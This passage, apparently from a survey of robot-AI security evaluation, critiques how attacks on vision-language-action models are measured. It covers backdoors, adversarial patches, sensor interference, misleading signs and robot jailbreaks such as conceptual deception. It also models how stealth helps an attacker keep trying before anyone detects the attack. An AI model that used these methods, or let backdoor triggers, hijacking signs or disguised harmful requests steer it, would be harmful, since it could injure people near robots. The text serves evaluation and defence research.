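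The choice of tasks affects which episodes count toward the score. When Xu and colleagues moved their backdoors to a different group of tasks, many episodes never reached the point where the trigger should appear, so they excluded those episodes.

| Trigger used in training | Episodes that counted, out of 200 | Success in those episodes | Success in all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 134 | 96.3% | 64.5% |
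| Visual and text | 110 | 99.1% | 54.5% |

The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how reliably the trigger works. But it reverses the ranking of the two attacks, and a robot that gets stuck early in its tasks would look more vulnerable than it is in practice.

### Three models in AttackVLA

Li and colleagues built the *AttackVLA* framework partly because researchers had tested most attacks on only one model, OpenVLA. They added two others, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, and ran the attacks on four groups of ten simulated LIBERO tasks. One group emphasises different objects, another different layouts, another different goals, and the fourth longer tasks. The table gives each attack's average over the four groups.

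| Attack | Type of success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA (patch) | Untargeted | 100% | 39.45% | Not run |
| UPA (patch) | Untargeted | 94.15% | 43.55% | Not run |
| TMA (patch) | Untargeted | 100% | 54.65% | 24.75% |
| PGD (altered image) | Static | 17.00% | 20.10% | 2.45% |
| FreezeVLA (altered image) | Static | 95.40% | 73.32% | 59.80% |
| RoboGCG (added text) | Static | 79.05% | 6.92% | 0% |
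| BadVLA (backdoor, digital trigger) | Untargeted | 100% | 99.50% | 98.75% |
| BadVLA (backdoor, physical-object trigger) | Untargeted | 98.05% | 98.30% | 98.65% |
| TabVLA (backdoor, visual trigger) | Static | 97.00% | 73.75% | 94.00% |
| TabVLA (backdoor, text trigger) | Static | 94.50% | 95.00% | 95.25% |
| TabVLA (backdoor, both triggers) | Static | 95.00% | 92.25% | 93.25% |
| BackdoorVLA (backdoor, both triggers) | Targeted | 75.35% | 51.63% | 48.23% |

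The original results table has no column for the type of success, and its caption mentions only the untargeted rate. A reader could easily conclude that BadVLA is a stronger attack than BackdoorVLA, although BackdoorVLA must meet the much stricter targeted criterion. Comparisons within a row are safest because the type of success stays the same.

Even along a row, the untargeted rates include failures that the attack did not cause. The same paper reports how often models with the BackdoorVLA backdoor succeed when no trigger is present, which is the best available check. Without the trigger, backdoored SpatialVLA models fail at almost the same rates as SpatialVLA does under the UADA patch.

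| Task group | SpatialVLA failures with the UADA patch | Failures of backdoored SpatialVLA with no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Layouts | 25.0% | 22.0% |
| Goals | 34.0% | 29.0% |
| Long tasks | 82.8% | 81.0% |
| Average | 39.45% | 39.0% |

The patch may thus have had almost no effect on SpatialVLA. The comparison isn't exact, because backdoor training could have made the model worse at its normal tasks. On OpenVLA, the backdoored model failed only 12.4% of the time without a trigger, so the patch probably caused most of UADA's 100% failure rate. The fall from 100% to 39.45% may therefore understate how differently the patch affected the two models.

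The fall in RoboGCG's score from 79.05% to 6.92% and then 0% is easier to interpret because the score is a static rate, and a working robot rarely stays still for a whole episode by accident.

### Action encoding as an explanation

Li and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their *action encoding*, the way a model represents movements. OpenVLA represents each action with seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides each number's range into 256 bins and gives each bin a code, much like a word in a language model's vocabulary. An attacker can look for an image or phrase that makes the model output the wrong code.

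π0-fast uses an encoding called FAST, which compresses a whole chunk of movements into a short string of codes. No single code stands for "move left by this much", so UADA and UPA, which are written for bins, have nothing to aim at. The missing results for π0-fast mean that these two attacks don't fit the model, not that it would resist every patch.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because the three models also differ in training and in how they process images. For example, SpatialVLA adds information about depth and position. Li and colleagues also classify SpatialVLA's encoding as a type of binning, so the distinction between bins and FAST can't explain why UADA did so much worse on SpatialVLA than on OpenVLA. And FreezeVLA froze π0-fast in 59.80% of trials despite that model's FAST encoding.

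Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *VLA-Hijack*. They made two kinds of patch on one copy of OpenVLA, then tested them unchanged on other models. The first, an older attack, is designed to change OpenVLA's actions. The second is designed to make the model mistake the patch for the robot's arm, which any VLA must find in the image before planning a movement. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO groups, with 500 episodes per group.

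| Model | No attack | Patch aimed at actions | Patch aimed at visual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.6% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA | 8.3% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

UniVLA and CronusVLA encode actions differently from OpenVLA, and the older patch, which was aimed at actions, transferred poorly to both. The newer patch, which avoids the action encoding, transferred well to UniVLA. This suggests that the older patch depended on OpenVLA's encoding. But the newer patch had little effect on CronusVLA, so avoiding the action encoding was not enough. CronusVLA also uses several successive images instead of one, which may matter.

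Fu and colleagues report an average transfer rate of 61.64% for their patch, but that average includes three other copies of OpenVLA, each trained on a different group of tasks. For UniVLA and CronusVLA alone, the average is 47.3%, compared with 6.7% without an attack.

An attacker may not need the target model's actions. *TAPDreamer* (2026) describes a patch that was made with only a publicly available image encoder and disrupted several world-action models in closed-loop tests.

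The number of cameras is another possible cause. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested interference with robots' sensors and attributed the resilience of π0 and π0-fast to their multiple cameras. The two models come from the same family, but π0-fast represents actions as codes, while π0 generates continuous movements. When a simulated attack cut and misaligned the camera images, both still completed about 76% of tasks, while OpenVLA completed 2%. The use of codes therefore made little difference under this attack, although it could matter more for attacks that target it.

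A direct test would be to train one model twice on the same data, once with bins and once with FAST, and build the strongest possible patch for each version. Training it once with one camera and once with two would test the other explanation.

### From simulation to a Franka arm

Li and colleagues also tried three attacks on π0-fast while it controlled a Franka arm, a common research robot with seven joints. They report 200 trials, apparently for each attack.

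| Attack | Type of success | Simulation average | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMA | Untargeted | 24.75% | 42.5% |
| TabVLA (visual trigger) | Static | 94.00% | 20% |
| BackdoorVLA | Targeted | 48.23% | 50% |

One attack seems to have become stronger on hardware, another much weaker, and a third to have stayed the same, but the tasks changed along with the robot. The simulation averages cover 40 tasks, while the physical tests involved putting a cup or a piece of fried chicken on a plate, or putting the chicken in a rubbish can.

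The TMA result is the hardest to interpret because the paper's main text gives no success rate for the unattacked model on the arm. The closest figure is 60%, the clean success rate of the models with the BackdoorVLA backdoor. If the unattacked model also succeeded 60% of the time, it would fail in 40% of trials, and the TMA patch would have added only 2.5 percentage points to the failure rate. With 200 trials with the patch and 200 without, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −7 to +12 points. If the unattacked model succeeded 95% of the time, the patch would have added 37.5 points.

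The simulated TMA figure has the same problem. Backdoored π0-fast failed 24.5% of simulated episodes with no trigger, nearly the same as the 24.75% under TMA. Lu and colleagues list a lower failure rate of 14.5% for π0-fast on the same four groups, which would mean TMA added about 10 points. So the increase from 24.75% to 42.5% may only show that the physical tasks were harder for the robot.

TMA's score may also omit what its designers wanted to measure. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, which introduced TMA, presents it as a targeted attack, but Li and colleagues count any failed task as a successful attack.

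TabVLA's fall from 94% to 20% is too large to be chance, since the 95% interval for the physical result is about 15% to 26%. TabVLA is an earlier name for DropVLA, and Xu and colleagues report the same 20% over 200 trials with the same model, arm and tasks, so this is almost certainly the same experiment. They attribute the fall to the trigger moving across the camera image as the robot moves. In simulation, shifting the trigger to the centre of the image nearly eliminated the attack, which supports this explanation. But the physical test also used a different trigger, a blue cube in the scene instead of a red dot added to the image.

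The success criterion may have changed too. *AttackVLA* defines static success as the arm staying still throughout the trial, but describes a physical TabVLA attack in which the arm carried the chicken halfway and then dropped it. Xu and colleagues instead refer to a separate "physical-world metric" but do not define it.

The similarity between BackdoorVLA's two scores could be a coincidence. Its simulated rate on π0-fast ranged from 10% to 82.2% across the four task groups, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different average. The paper also reports an average of 43.20% for what appears to be the same simulated setting.

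A robot that often fails the user's tasks will often fail the attacker's too. Dividing each targeted rate by the clean success rate gives 48.23/75.5, or 64%, in simulation and 50/60, or 83%, on the arm. By this measure, the attack was more effective on the arm. The calculation assumes that the attacker's task is as difficult as the user's, which Li and colleagues did not test.

Some backdoors' success rates drop much less than TabVLA's between simulation and real robots. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studied backdoors that persist after the robot's owner trains the model further. Its attack averaged 91.0% success in simulation and 79.8% on real robots, while BadVLA averaged 38.8% and 36.6%. BadVLA had scored almost 100% in *AttackVLA*, where nobody retrained the model after the attack. Further training can therefore affect an attack's success more than the switch from simulation to a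 real robot.

### Matching simulated interference to real interference

Lu and colleagues used a three-step method they call "Real-Sim-Real" to study eight attacks that interfere with sensors, six on cameras and two on microphones.

First, they collected the effects of eight real attacks. They recorded what the sensors picked up during laser blinding, light projection and both microphone attacks. For the other four, they used methods or effects that earlier studies had documented.

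Next, they reproduced the effects in LIBERO. To simulate laser blinding, for example, they added the recorded glare to each simulated image with a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for a weak, medium or strong attack. They tested four models this way and used the simulator to choose settings for the physical attacks.

Finally, they carried out the attacks on a Franka arm fitted with two cameras and a microphone. The arm had to pick up a block and place it elsewhere, with ten trials for each combination of model and attack. The table shows how often two of the models completed their tasks. The simulated figures are averages over the four LIBERO groups and use the strongest setting for the camera attacks.

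| Attack | π0, simulated | π0, real | π0-fast, simulated | π0-fast, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10/10 | 86% | 10/10 |
| Light projection | 91% | 1/10 | 84% | 0/10 |
| Coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference | 93% | 6/10 | 84% | 0/10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0/10 | 61% | 0/10 |
| Blocked voice command | 18% | 0/10 | 38% | 3/10 |
| False voice command | 78% | 9/10 | 86% | 9/10 |

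The physical and simulated results align for the voice attacks but not for most of the camera attacks, although Lu and colleagues describe them as strongly aligned. Light projection barely affected either model in simulation but made both fail almost every trial on the real arm. π0 succeeded in one of ten real trials. Even with so few trials, the 95% interval for its success rate is 2% to 40%, far below the 91% in simulation.

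The simulated images may have been too mild. The recording captures what an attack looks like, but somebody has to choose the weight that corresponds to a real laser or projector at a given distance. The conference paper does not report how closely the simulated images matched real ones from the robot's cameras. The models may also have been more fragile on the real arm, where they had learned from only an hour of demonstrations in the new setting. Running the real block task in the simulator, with images recorded during the physical attacks, would help distinguish between these explanations.

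Simulation can thus overstate or understate the danger of an attack. TabVLA looked far more dangerous in simulation than on hardware, while light projection looked almost harmless in simulation.

Attacks made from real images can also be tested in a simulator. Fu and colleagues made patches using photographs of real robots and tested them in LIBERO. Their own patch caused failure in 63.7% of episodes and the older patches in 18% to 21%, while 13% of episodes failed with no attack. A plain picture of a robot arm caused failure in 23.5%, more than any of the older patches.

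### CHAI's three applications

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used misleading signs to attack vision-language models that make decisions for vehicles. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives success rates of up to 95.5% for tracking objects from a drone, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for landing a drone. The best results for the same tasks in the paper's revised tables are 92.5%, 81.8% and 72.8%.

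These rates don't show that tracking drones are easier to hijack than cars, because the models answered different questions and no vehicle had to move. In all three tests, an attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about images. The tracking model decided whether a particular car was the police car it was looking for, the landing model chose between two rooftops, and the driving model chose an action such as stopping or turning.

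The drone images were simulated, and the researchers labelled the correct answers by hand. The driving images were instead real street photographs from six cameras, and the answer treated as correct was the one the model gave most often in 11 runs without an attack.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the task. The next table shows how often two older models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, gave the attacker's answer on images that the researchers did not use to design the signs.

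| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |

Which task the sign affected more depended on the model. For GPT-4o, the sign added about 80 points in driving and 71 in landing. For InternVL, it added only 18 points in driving and 30 in landing.

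Burbano and colleagues also ran a closed-loop landing test in a simulator, where the sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. This is higher than the rate for still images, but in the simulator the unsafe roof was covered in debris instead of people, and every run followed the same flight path.

On a small robotic car, GPT-4o chose to keep driving towards an obstacle in 87.8% of cases when a printed sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when the sign stood to the side. The rates for InternVL were 54.3% and 42.1%. Without a sign, GPT-4o made this choice in 4.3% of cases and InternVL in 17.4%. These figures appear to count decisions on photographs from the car's camera rather than collisions, so they are good evidence only that printed signs work in real lighting.

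### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair comparison changes one feature at a time. To compare two robot bodies, a tester would keep the model, cameras, task and attack the same. To compare simulation with hardware, the tester would rebuild the real table in the simulator and use the same starting positions.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2026), a benchmark for testing how well VLAs cope with change, varies object layout, background, lighting, camera view, the arm's starting pose and the wording of instructions, among other conditions that are useful to match when comparing results. Weather also matters in outdoor tests. In *CHAI*, simulated rain lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4o in tracking from 91.0% to 80.1%, but raised it against InternVL in landing from 52.2% to 62.5%.

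Some features cannot be the same on both robots, so the tester has to decide what to keep equal. To judge practical risk, it is better to fix the patch's size in centimetres, so that both attackers use the same piece of paper. Fixing the share of the image that the patch covers is better for comparing models, because both then face the same amount of interference. If the danger is physical, time limits should be in seconds, because 25 steps may last a twentieth of a second on one system and several seconds on another.

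The tester should give the attacker the same access, preparation time and number of attempts on each robot, and report results for both the unchanged attack and a version rebuilt for the new target. If one robot has an automatic stop, the simulator should have an equivalent one, and the results should show how often the stop activated.

The tasks should be ones that both robots usually complete without an attack. A robot with a clean success rate of 60% can lose at most 60 points, while one that starts at 98% has much further to fall. The comparison is then between two drops in success:

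(S₀ − S₁) on robot A − (S₀ − S₁) on robot B

If S₀ is the clean success rate and S₁ the success rate under attack, the drop in success is S₀ − S₁. Comparing the drops in two settings requires four measured rates, so the difference between the drops is more uncertain than any one rate. With n independent trials for each rate, the 95% margin of error for that difference is at most about 1.96/√n, which is 14 percentage points for 200 trials per rate and 62 points for ten. Reducing the margin to 10 points could take about 384 trials per rate, or more than 1,500 in all.

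## Comparing attacks under different threat models and combining the scores

Two attacks on the same robot and task may require very different access. One attacker can alter the data that trains the robot's model, while another can only place an object in the room where the robot works. Suppose the first makes the arm drop a cup in 95% of episodes and the second in 60%. Ranking the first attack higher doesn't help either attacker choose, because neither can use the other's method.

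A defender also can't use the ranking to judge which threat is greater. If one of every 10,000 robots runs a poisoned model and 100 get a malicious visitor, the poisoned data will affect about one robot and the object about 60. Swapping the two numbers reverses the result, and the success rates don't measure either one. The two threats also need different defences, since checking where training data came from doesn't stop an attack that uses an object on the table.

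### Matched threat models

The simplest solution is to compare attacks only within matched threat models, much as *ANNIE* compares them only within a severity level. The usual labels (white-, grey- and black-box) are too coarse for this. Liu, Guo and colleagues add a "system-level" attacker, who can reach the robot's network links, credentials or cloud services, and treat physical closeness as a separate dimension. They also classify each attack by the first part of the system that the attacker can directly corrupt, so a backdoor counts as an attack on training even if an object in the room later triggers it.

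Attacks under different threat models can still be worth comparing if one attacker can do everything the other can. For example, an attacker whose backdoor needs a trigger object must alter the training data and enter the room, while a visitor can only enter the room. If the backdoor works 95% of the time and the visitor's best attack works 60% of the time, access to the training data raises the success rate by 35 percentage points for someone who can already enter the room.

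Liu, Guo and colleagues want testers to run every family of attack on the same set of tasks, which the robot completes when nobody attacks it. They say this would allow meaningful comparisons of the risks of different entry points. Using the same tasks would make the success rates more comparable, but risk also depends on how many attackers have each kind of access.

### Success as a function of budget

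Attackers with the same access may have different budgets. A tester can measure success at several budgets and report the whole curve, as in this invented example.

| Queries to the model | Quick attack | Slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 5% |
| 100 | 45% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 90% |

A study that allowed 10 queries would find the quick attack seven times as effective as the slow one, while a study that allowed 1,000 would find the slow one nearly twice as effective. Both results would be correct for their budgets, but only the curve shows that the ranking changes somewhere above 100 queries.

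For attacks on training, the budget is the amount of data the attacker alters. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of persistent backdoors and poisoned feedback each use their own set-up, which makes comparisons between methods unreliable. It calls for a benchmark with standard poisoning budgets and a standard list of triggers. Testing each attack at several budgets would be better than testing at one, because a single budget gives only one point on the curve of attack success against budget.

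A curve has room for only one resource at a time, so budget curves work best within a threat model.

### Attacks that no other attack beats

A tester who doesn't want to decide how much stealth is worth can list the attacks that no other attack beats. One attack beats another if it is at least as good on success, stealth and cheapness, and better on at least one. In the example below, each measure runs from 0 to 1.

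| Attack | Success | Stealth | Cheapness | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | None |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | None |
| C | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.6 | None |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | B |

An attacker who can use all four has no reason to choose D. The list doesn't rank A, B and C.

The list also gets less useful as the number of measures grows. If 20 attacks had unrelated scores, an average of 3.6 would stay on the list with two measures, 7.3 with three and about 18 with seven. Small measurement errors can also keep an attack on the list by making it score slightly better on cost than a far more effective attack. Testers can reduce this problem by ignoring differences smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

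### A single weighted score

A weighted score always produces a ranking. The tester multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results.

| Weights for success, stealth and cheapness | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Equal | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Which of these two attacks wins depends only on the weight on stealth, with A winning below one third and B above. Anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner.

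The scales matter as much as the weights. Suppose cheapness is 1 minus the ratio of an attack's cost to that of the most expensive attack in the study. If A costs 2,000, B costs 5,000 and the most expensive attack costs 10,000, A and B get the 0.8 and 0.5 in the table. Adding an unrelated attack that costs 50,000 raises these to 0.96 and 0.90. With equal weights, A and B were tied, but B now beats A by 0.77 to 0.69, although neither attack has changed.

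Adding the scores also lets an attack make up for total failure on one measure by doing well on the others. A blank sheet of paper on the table never disrupts the robot, but it arouses no suspicion and costs almost nothing, so it scores about 0.5 with the first set of weights. Multiplying the three measures would give the sheet a score of zero, but would also put B ahead of A (0.24 against 0.14). Choosing to multiply needs as much justification as choosing a set of weights.

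No set of weights gives C the highest score, because the average of A's and B's scores is better than C's score on every measure. But a weighted score doesn't account for minimum requirements, and C is the only option for an attacker who needs a success rate of at least 0.65 and stealth of at least 0.4.

### Success before detection

Success and stealth can be combined without arbitrary weights if the attacker's aim is clear. As with the sticker in the kitchen, suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or somebody notices a failure and ends the campaign. If 40% of attempts succeed and defenders detect 30% of failures, each attempt has three possible results:

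- 40% succeed.
- 18% fail and end the campaign (0.6 × 0.3).
- 42% fail unnoticed, so the attacker tries again.

The chance of eventual success is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.18), or about 69%. In general, for a success rate p and a detection rate d among failures, it is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The same reasoning gives a budget curve.

| Attempts the attacker can afford | No detection | 30% of failures detected |
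|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 5 | 92% | 68% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 69% |

With detection, a larger budget soon stops helping. After three attempts, better stealth is worth more to this attacker than more money.

Suppose attack A succeeds in 90% of attempts and has a stealth score of 0.2, while attack B succeeds in 60% and has a stealth score of 0.8. If a score of 0.2 means that defenders detect 80% of failures, an attacker who retries until they succeed or are detected has a 92% chance of success with A and 88% with B. A does better because it rarely fails, even though it is far easier to notice. B is better for an attacker who wants to cause harm repeatedly, if successes are as noticeable as failures. A would then succeed 1.1 times on average before detection ends the campaign (0.9/0.8), and B three times (0.6/0.2).

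These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the rates stay the same. They also require a detection rate for whole attempts, which many robot studies don't report.

### RoboJailBench

*RoboJailBench*, the jailbreak benchmark from May 2026, combines two scores for the defender instead of the attacker. Its 18 categories of harm come from ISO's robot safety standards, Asimov's Laws and reports of real incidents. Six cover physical safety, such as collisions, excessive force and crushing, and four cover private data. The other eight range from deception and discrimination to theft and weapons.

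Each test image has a harmful goal and a matching harmless one. In the force category, for example, the harmless goal is to hand over an object gently, and the harmful one is to hand it over with excessive force. The researchers wrote five pairs per category and generated 90 images to suit them. They also had a model write pairs for 500 images from five existing datasets.

The security rate is 1 minus the average success rate of the attacks in the test, and the utility rate is the share of harmless goals that the model accepts. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

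2 × security × utility / (security + utility)

With no attack, the five models scored as follows across all six image sets.

| Model | Harmful goals rejected | Harmless goals accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview | 88.4% | 97.6% | 92.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 96.2% | 99.5% | 97.8 |
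| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3% | 94.9% | 96.6 |

GPT-5.4 Nano has the best combined score, but it accepted more than twice as many harmful goals as Claude Haiku 4.5 (3.8% against 1.7%). A buyer who cares mainly about safety might prefer Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers then ran four attacks on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview with two defences: the plan checker RoboGuard and a prompt from Google researchers that reminds the model that the situation is real. The next table gives the success rates of the two strongest attacks without a defence, followed by the combined scores.

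| Image set | Conceptual deception | RoboPAIR | Score, no defence | Score, Google prompt | Score, RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 37% | 17% | 89.0 | 94.6 | 91.5 |
| RoboVQA | 96% | 78% | 57.1 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| RH20T | 99% | 69% | 56.4 | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| Robo2VLM | 29% | 25% | 84.8 | 97.4 | 91.0 |
| PhysicalAI-AV (driving) | 98% | 70% | 72.5 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| The benchmark's own images | 94% | 81% | 67.2 | 69.6 | 78.8 |

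Conceptual deception, which describes harmful acts in harmless-sounding terms, was the strongest attack on every set. Each defence scored best on three sets, so none was consistently better than the others.

Some of the weaker attacks did worse than no attack. On RH20T, the model accepted 35% of the harmful goals when the researchers simply asked, but only 30% under an attack called safety misalignment, and that 30% still counts as the attack's success rate.

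Averaging the attacks also makes the system look more secure than it is. On the driving images, the security rate without a defence is 57.5%, because two of the four attacks almost never worked. An attacker who knows all four would use conceptual deception, which worked 98% of the time. That would reduce the security rate to 2% and the combined score from 72.5 to 3.9. Adding a fifth attack that never works would raise the average security rate to 66%.

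The benchmark also scores RoboGuard differently. An attack on RoboGuard counts as a success only if the undefended model accepted the same request, so its attack success rate can never be higher than with no defence. The rate can rise with the Google prompt, as it did for RoboPAIR on the driving images, from 70% to 82%. RoboGuard also has a utility rate of 100% on every set, even where the undefended model accepted only 89% of harmless goals, probably because it judges plans instead of answering the original question. If its utility on RoboVQA were 89%, its score there would be 63.0, below that of the Google prompt.

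### What acceptance leaves unknown

*RoboJailBench* shows the model one still image and tells it to answer only "deny" if the request is malicious or "okay" if not. The researchers did not run any robots. An accepted request can still fail at a later stage, so Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that counting every accepted malicious request as a physical success systematically overestimates the risk.

The test can also overstate how often a robot would refuse. A working robot isn't normally reminded to judge whether each request is malicious. Sun and colleagues found that models refused far less often when controlling a robot than when responding in text, so a model that answers "deny" in this test may not refuse the same request in a kitchen.

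An "okay" also doesn't indicate how serious the outcome would be. Every pair counts equally, so agreeing to a rude greeting affects a model's score as much as agreeing to crush someone's hand. Physical outcomes matter less for the privacy categories, and a robot with a camera and a network connection could probably carry out many of those requests.

The utility rate has the same weakness. A robot that agrees to put the cup on the plate and then drops it still has perfect utility. The researchers suggest adding a physics simulator that updates the image as the scene changes, which would allow closed-loop tests.

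### CVSS and the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System

Computer security already has a widely used headline number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. If the flaw affects only the component that contains it, version 3 calculates the base score as follows:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

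Base score = Exploitability + Impact, up to a maximum of 10

The first four inputs describe how remotely the attacker can act (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user must take part (UI). The other three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system rounds the score up to one decimal place and gives zero if there is no impact.

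*Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte et al., 2018) scores a flaw that lets anyone on the network control certain educational robots. The flaw's exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, and its impact score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44²) = 5.18. Their sum rounds up to 9.1, which is rated "critical".

None of these inputs is a success rate or a measure of stealth, and none describes physical injury. The researchers therefore proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), which makes four main changes to CVSS:

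- A safety term adds up to 2.7 points if the flaw could harm people, or up to 1.2 if it could harm only the robot's surroundings.
- An age factor raises exploitability by up to 50% for flaws that have been public for years.
- The access categories separate a robot's internal network from outside ones, and robots in public places from those in restricted or isolated areas.
- Flaws in shared software libraries get a score based on the worst plausible outcome, instead of zero.

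| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised control of educational robots | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Command injection in a telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10 |
| Memory error in an industrial arm's network service | 10 | 10 |
| Communication software that never shuts down | 0 | 5.9 |

The first score falls because the attacker would usually need to be nearby and get into a restricted area, such as a home. The last rises mostly because the researchers assumed the fault could harm people.

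The safety term can add little to a score that is already near the maximum of 10. A flaw that gives a remote attacker complete control without a password scores 9.8 in CVSS. RVSS raises that to 10 whether the danger is to people or to the floor, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues say the telepresence robot poses little danger, but the safety term still raises its score from 9.0 to 10.

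RVSS is used mainly in its creators' own database. Alias Robotics states in its *Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* that it rates entries with RVSS. But when some of the same researchers reported 38 flaws in three consumer robots in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, March 2026), they used CVSS 3.1 base scores. They gave 9.1 to a window-cleaning robot's missing authentication, which could let someone nearby switch off the suction while the robot is on a window. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a co-author of both papers, describes RVSS as 2018 work on what CVSS misses, then reports the new flaws with CVSS.

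CVSS itself has since added safety, in version 4.0. SecurityWeek reported that FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, called this a key enhancement. According to CERT/CC's *Safety*, assessors mark safety as "present" if the consequences are at least "marginal" under IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related control systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that supplemental metrics such as this one don't change the final score.

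Safety can change the score through a separate group of environmental metrics. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* defines safety in these metrics as the impact on people who can predictably be injured if somebody exploits the flaw. The robot's owner normally has to supply this information. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of flaws, scores only the base metrics, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics* page. A buyer who looks up a robot's flaw there will therefore usually find a score that leaves out physical injury.

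### Two proposals for reporting results

Two 2026 surveys recommend several measures instead of one score. The August survey, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, lists seven dimensions for evaluating attacks. The July survey, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, lists seven families of metrics for robots that use world models to predict what will happen next, and these only partly overlap with the August survey's dimensions.

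| Subject | August survey | July survey |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Clean utility | Task utility |
| Attack success | Rates at each stage, from acceptance to outcome | Targeted actions, hijacked movements, activated triggers |
| Stealth | Separate dimension | Combined with persistence |
| Persistence | Separate dimension | Combined with stealth |
| Transfer to other models or robots | Separate dimension | Not a separate family |
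| Robustness to real light, distance and noise | Separate dimension | Not a separate family |
| Attacker's cost and access | Separate dimension | Not a separate family |
| Safety violations | Not a separate dimension | Separate family |
| Quality of the model's predictions | Not included | Separate family |
| Harmful actions that the model predicted were safe | Not included | Separate family |
| Cost of the defence | Discussed separately | Separate family |

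The most important omission for comparing attacks is the attacker's cost in the July list and severity in the August list. Severity matters because a robot can reach the attacker's goal with or without endangering anyone.

The July survey's measure of false safety predictions is useful when a world model acts as a safety check. If the model approves 90 of 100 planned movements and 9 of those 90 break a safety rule, the rate is 9% of all movements or 10% of approved ones. A paper therefore needs to state which denominator it uses.

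The August survey also proposes three levels of testing. Level 1 uses standard simulators for large, repeatable experiments. Level 2 checks whether altered inputs still work after passing through realistic sensors. Level 3 tests the attack and defence on a real robot in a closed loop, with precautions such as a safety cage, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

Testers shouldn't require an attack to succeed at one of these levels before trying it at the next. The light-projection attack that Lu and colleagues tested had almost no effect in simulation, but it made a real arm fail nearly every trial. A tester who took only the strongest simulated attacks to Level 3 would have missed it.

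The July survey's protocol specifies what to record. Testers should:

1. State where the attack enters and which property of the world model it targets.
2. Log the predicted outcome, the safety decision and the actual outcome of each attacked episode.
3. Search for the positions, layouts and lighting in which the attack works best.
4. Keep testing after the attack ends, to measure how long its effects last and how long detection and recovery take.

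Testers could follow both proposals at once. But the third step finds the worst case, so they should also report success under ordinary conditions. Otherwise, the attack with the longest search may look strongest.

### The case for one headline number

Some decisions need a ranking. A manufacturer with 38 known flaws can't fix them all at once, and its engineers may not have time to weigh seven measures for each. The National Vulnerability Database lists prioritizing repairs as a common use of CVSS. A consistent but imperfect score can be a better way to set those priorities than each engineer's intuition.

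In *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) matched 39 attacks with 35 defences and calculated a risk-weighted security score for each of three humanoid robots. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. They intend the scores for comparing robots and deciding which defences to pay for. A buyer without security specialists, such as a hospital, could use such a score much more easily than the full matrix of 1,365 combinations.

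A single score can give readers false confidence. A score of 79.5% doesn't mean the robot would resist 79.5% of attacks. The researchers tested their scoring with a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. The analysis can show whether a ranking is stable, but not whether the score measures the risks in a particular hospital.

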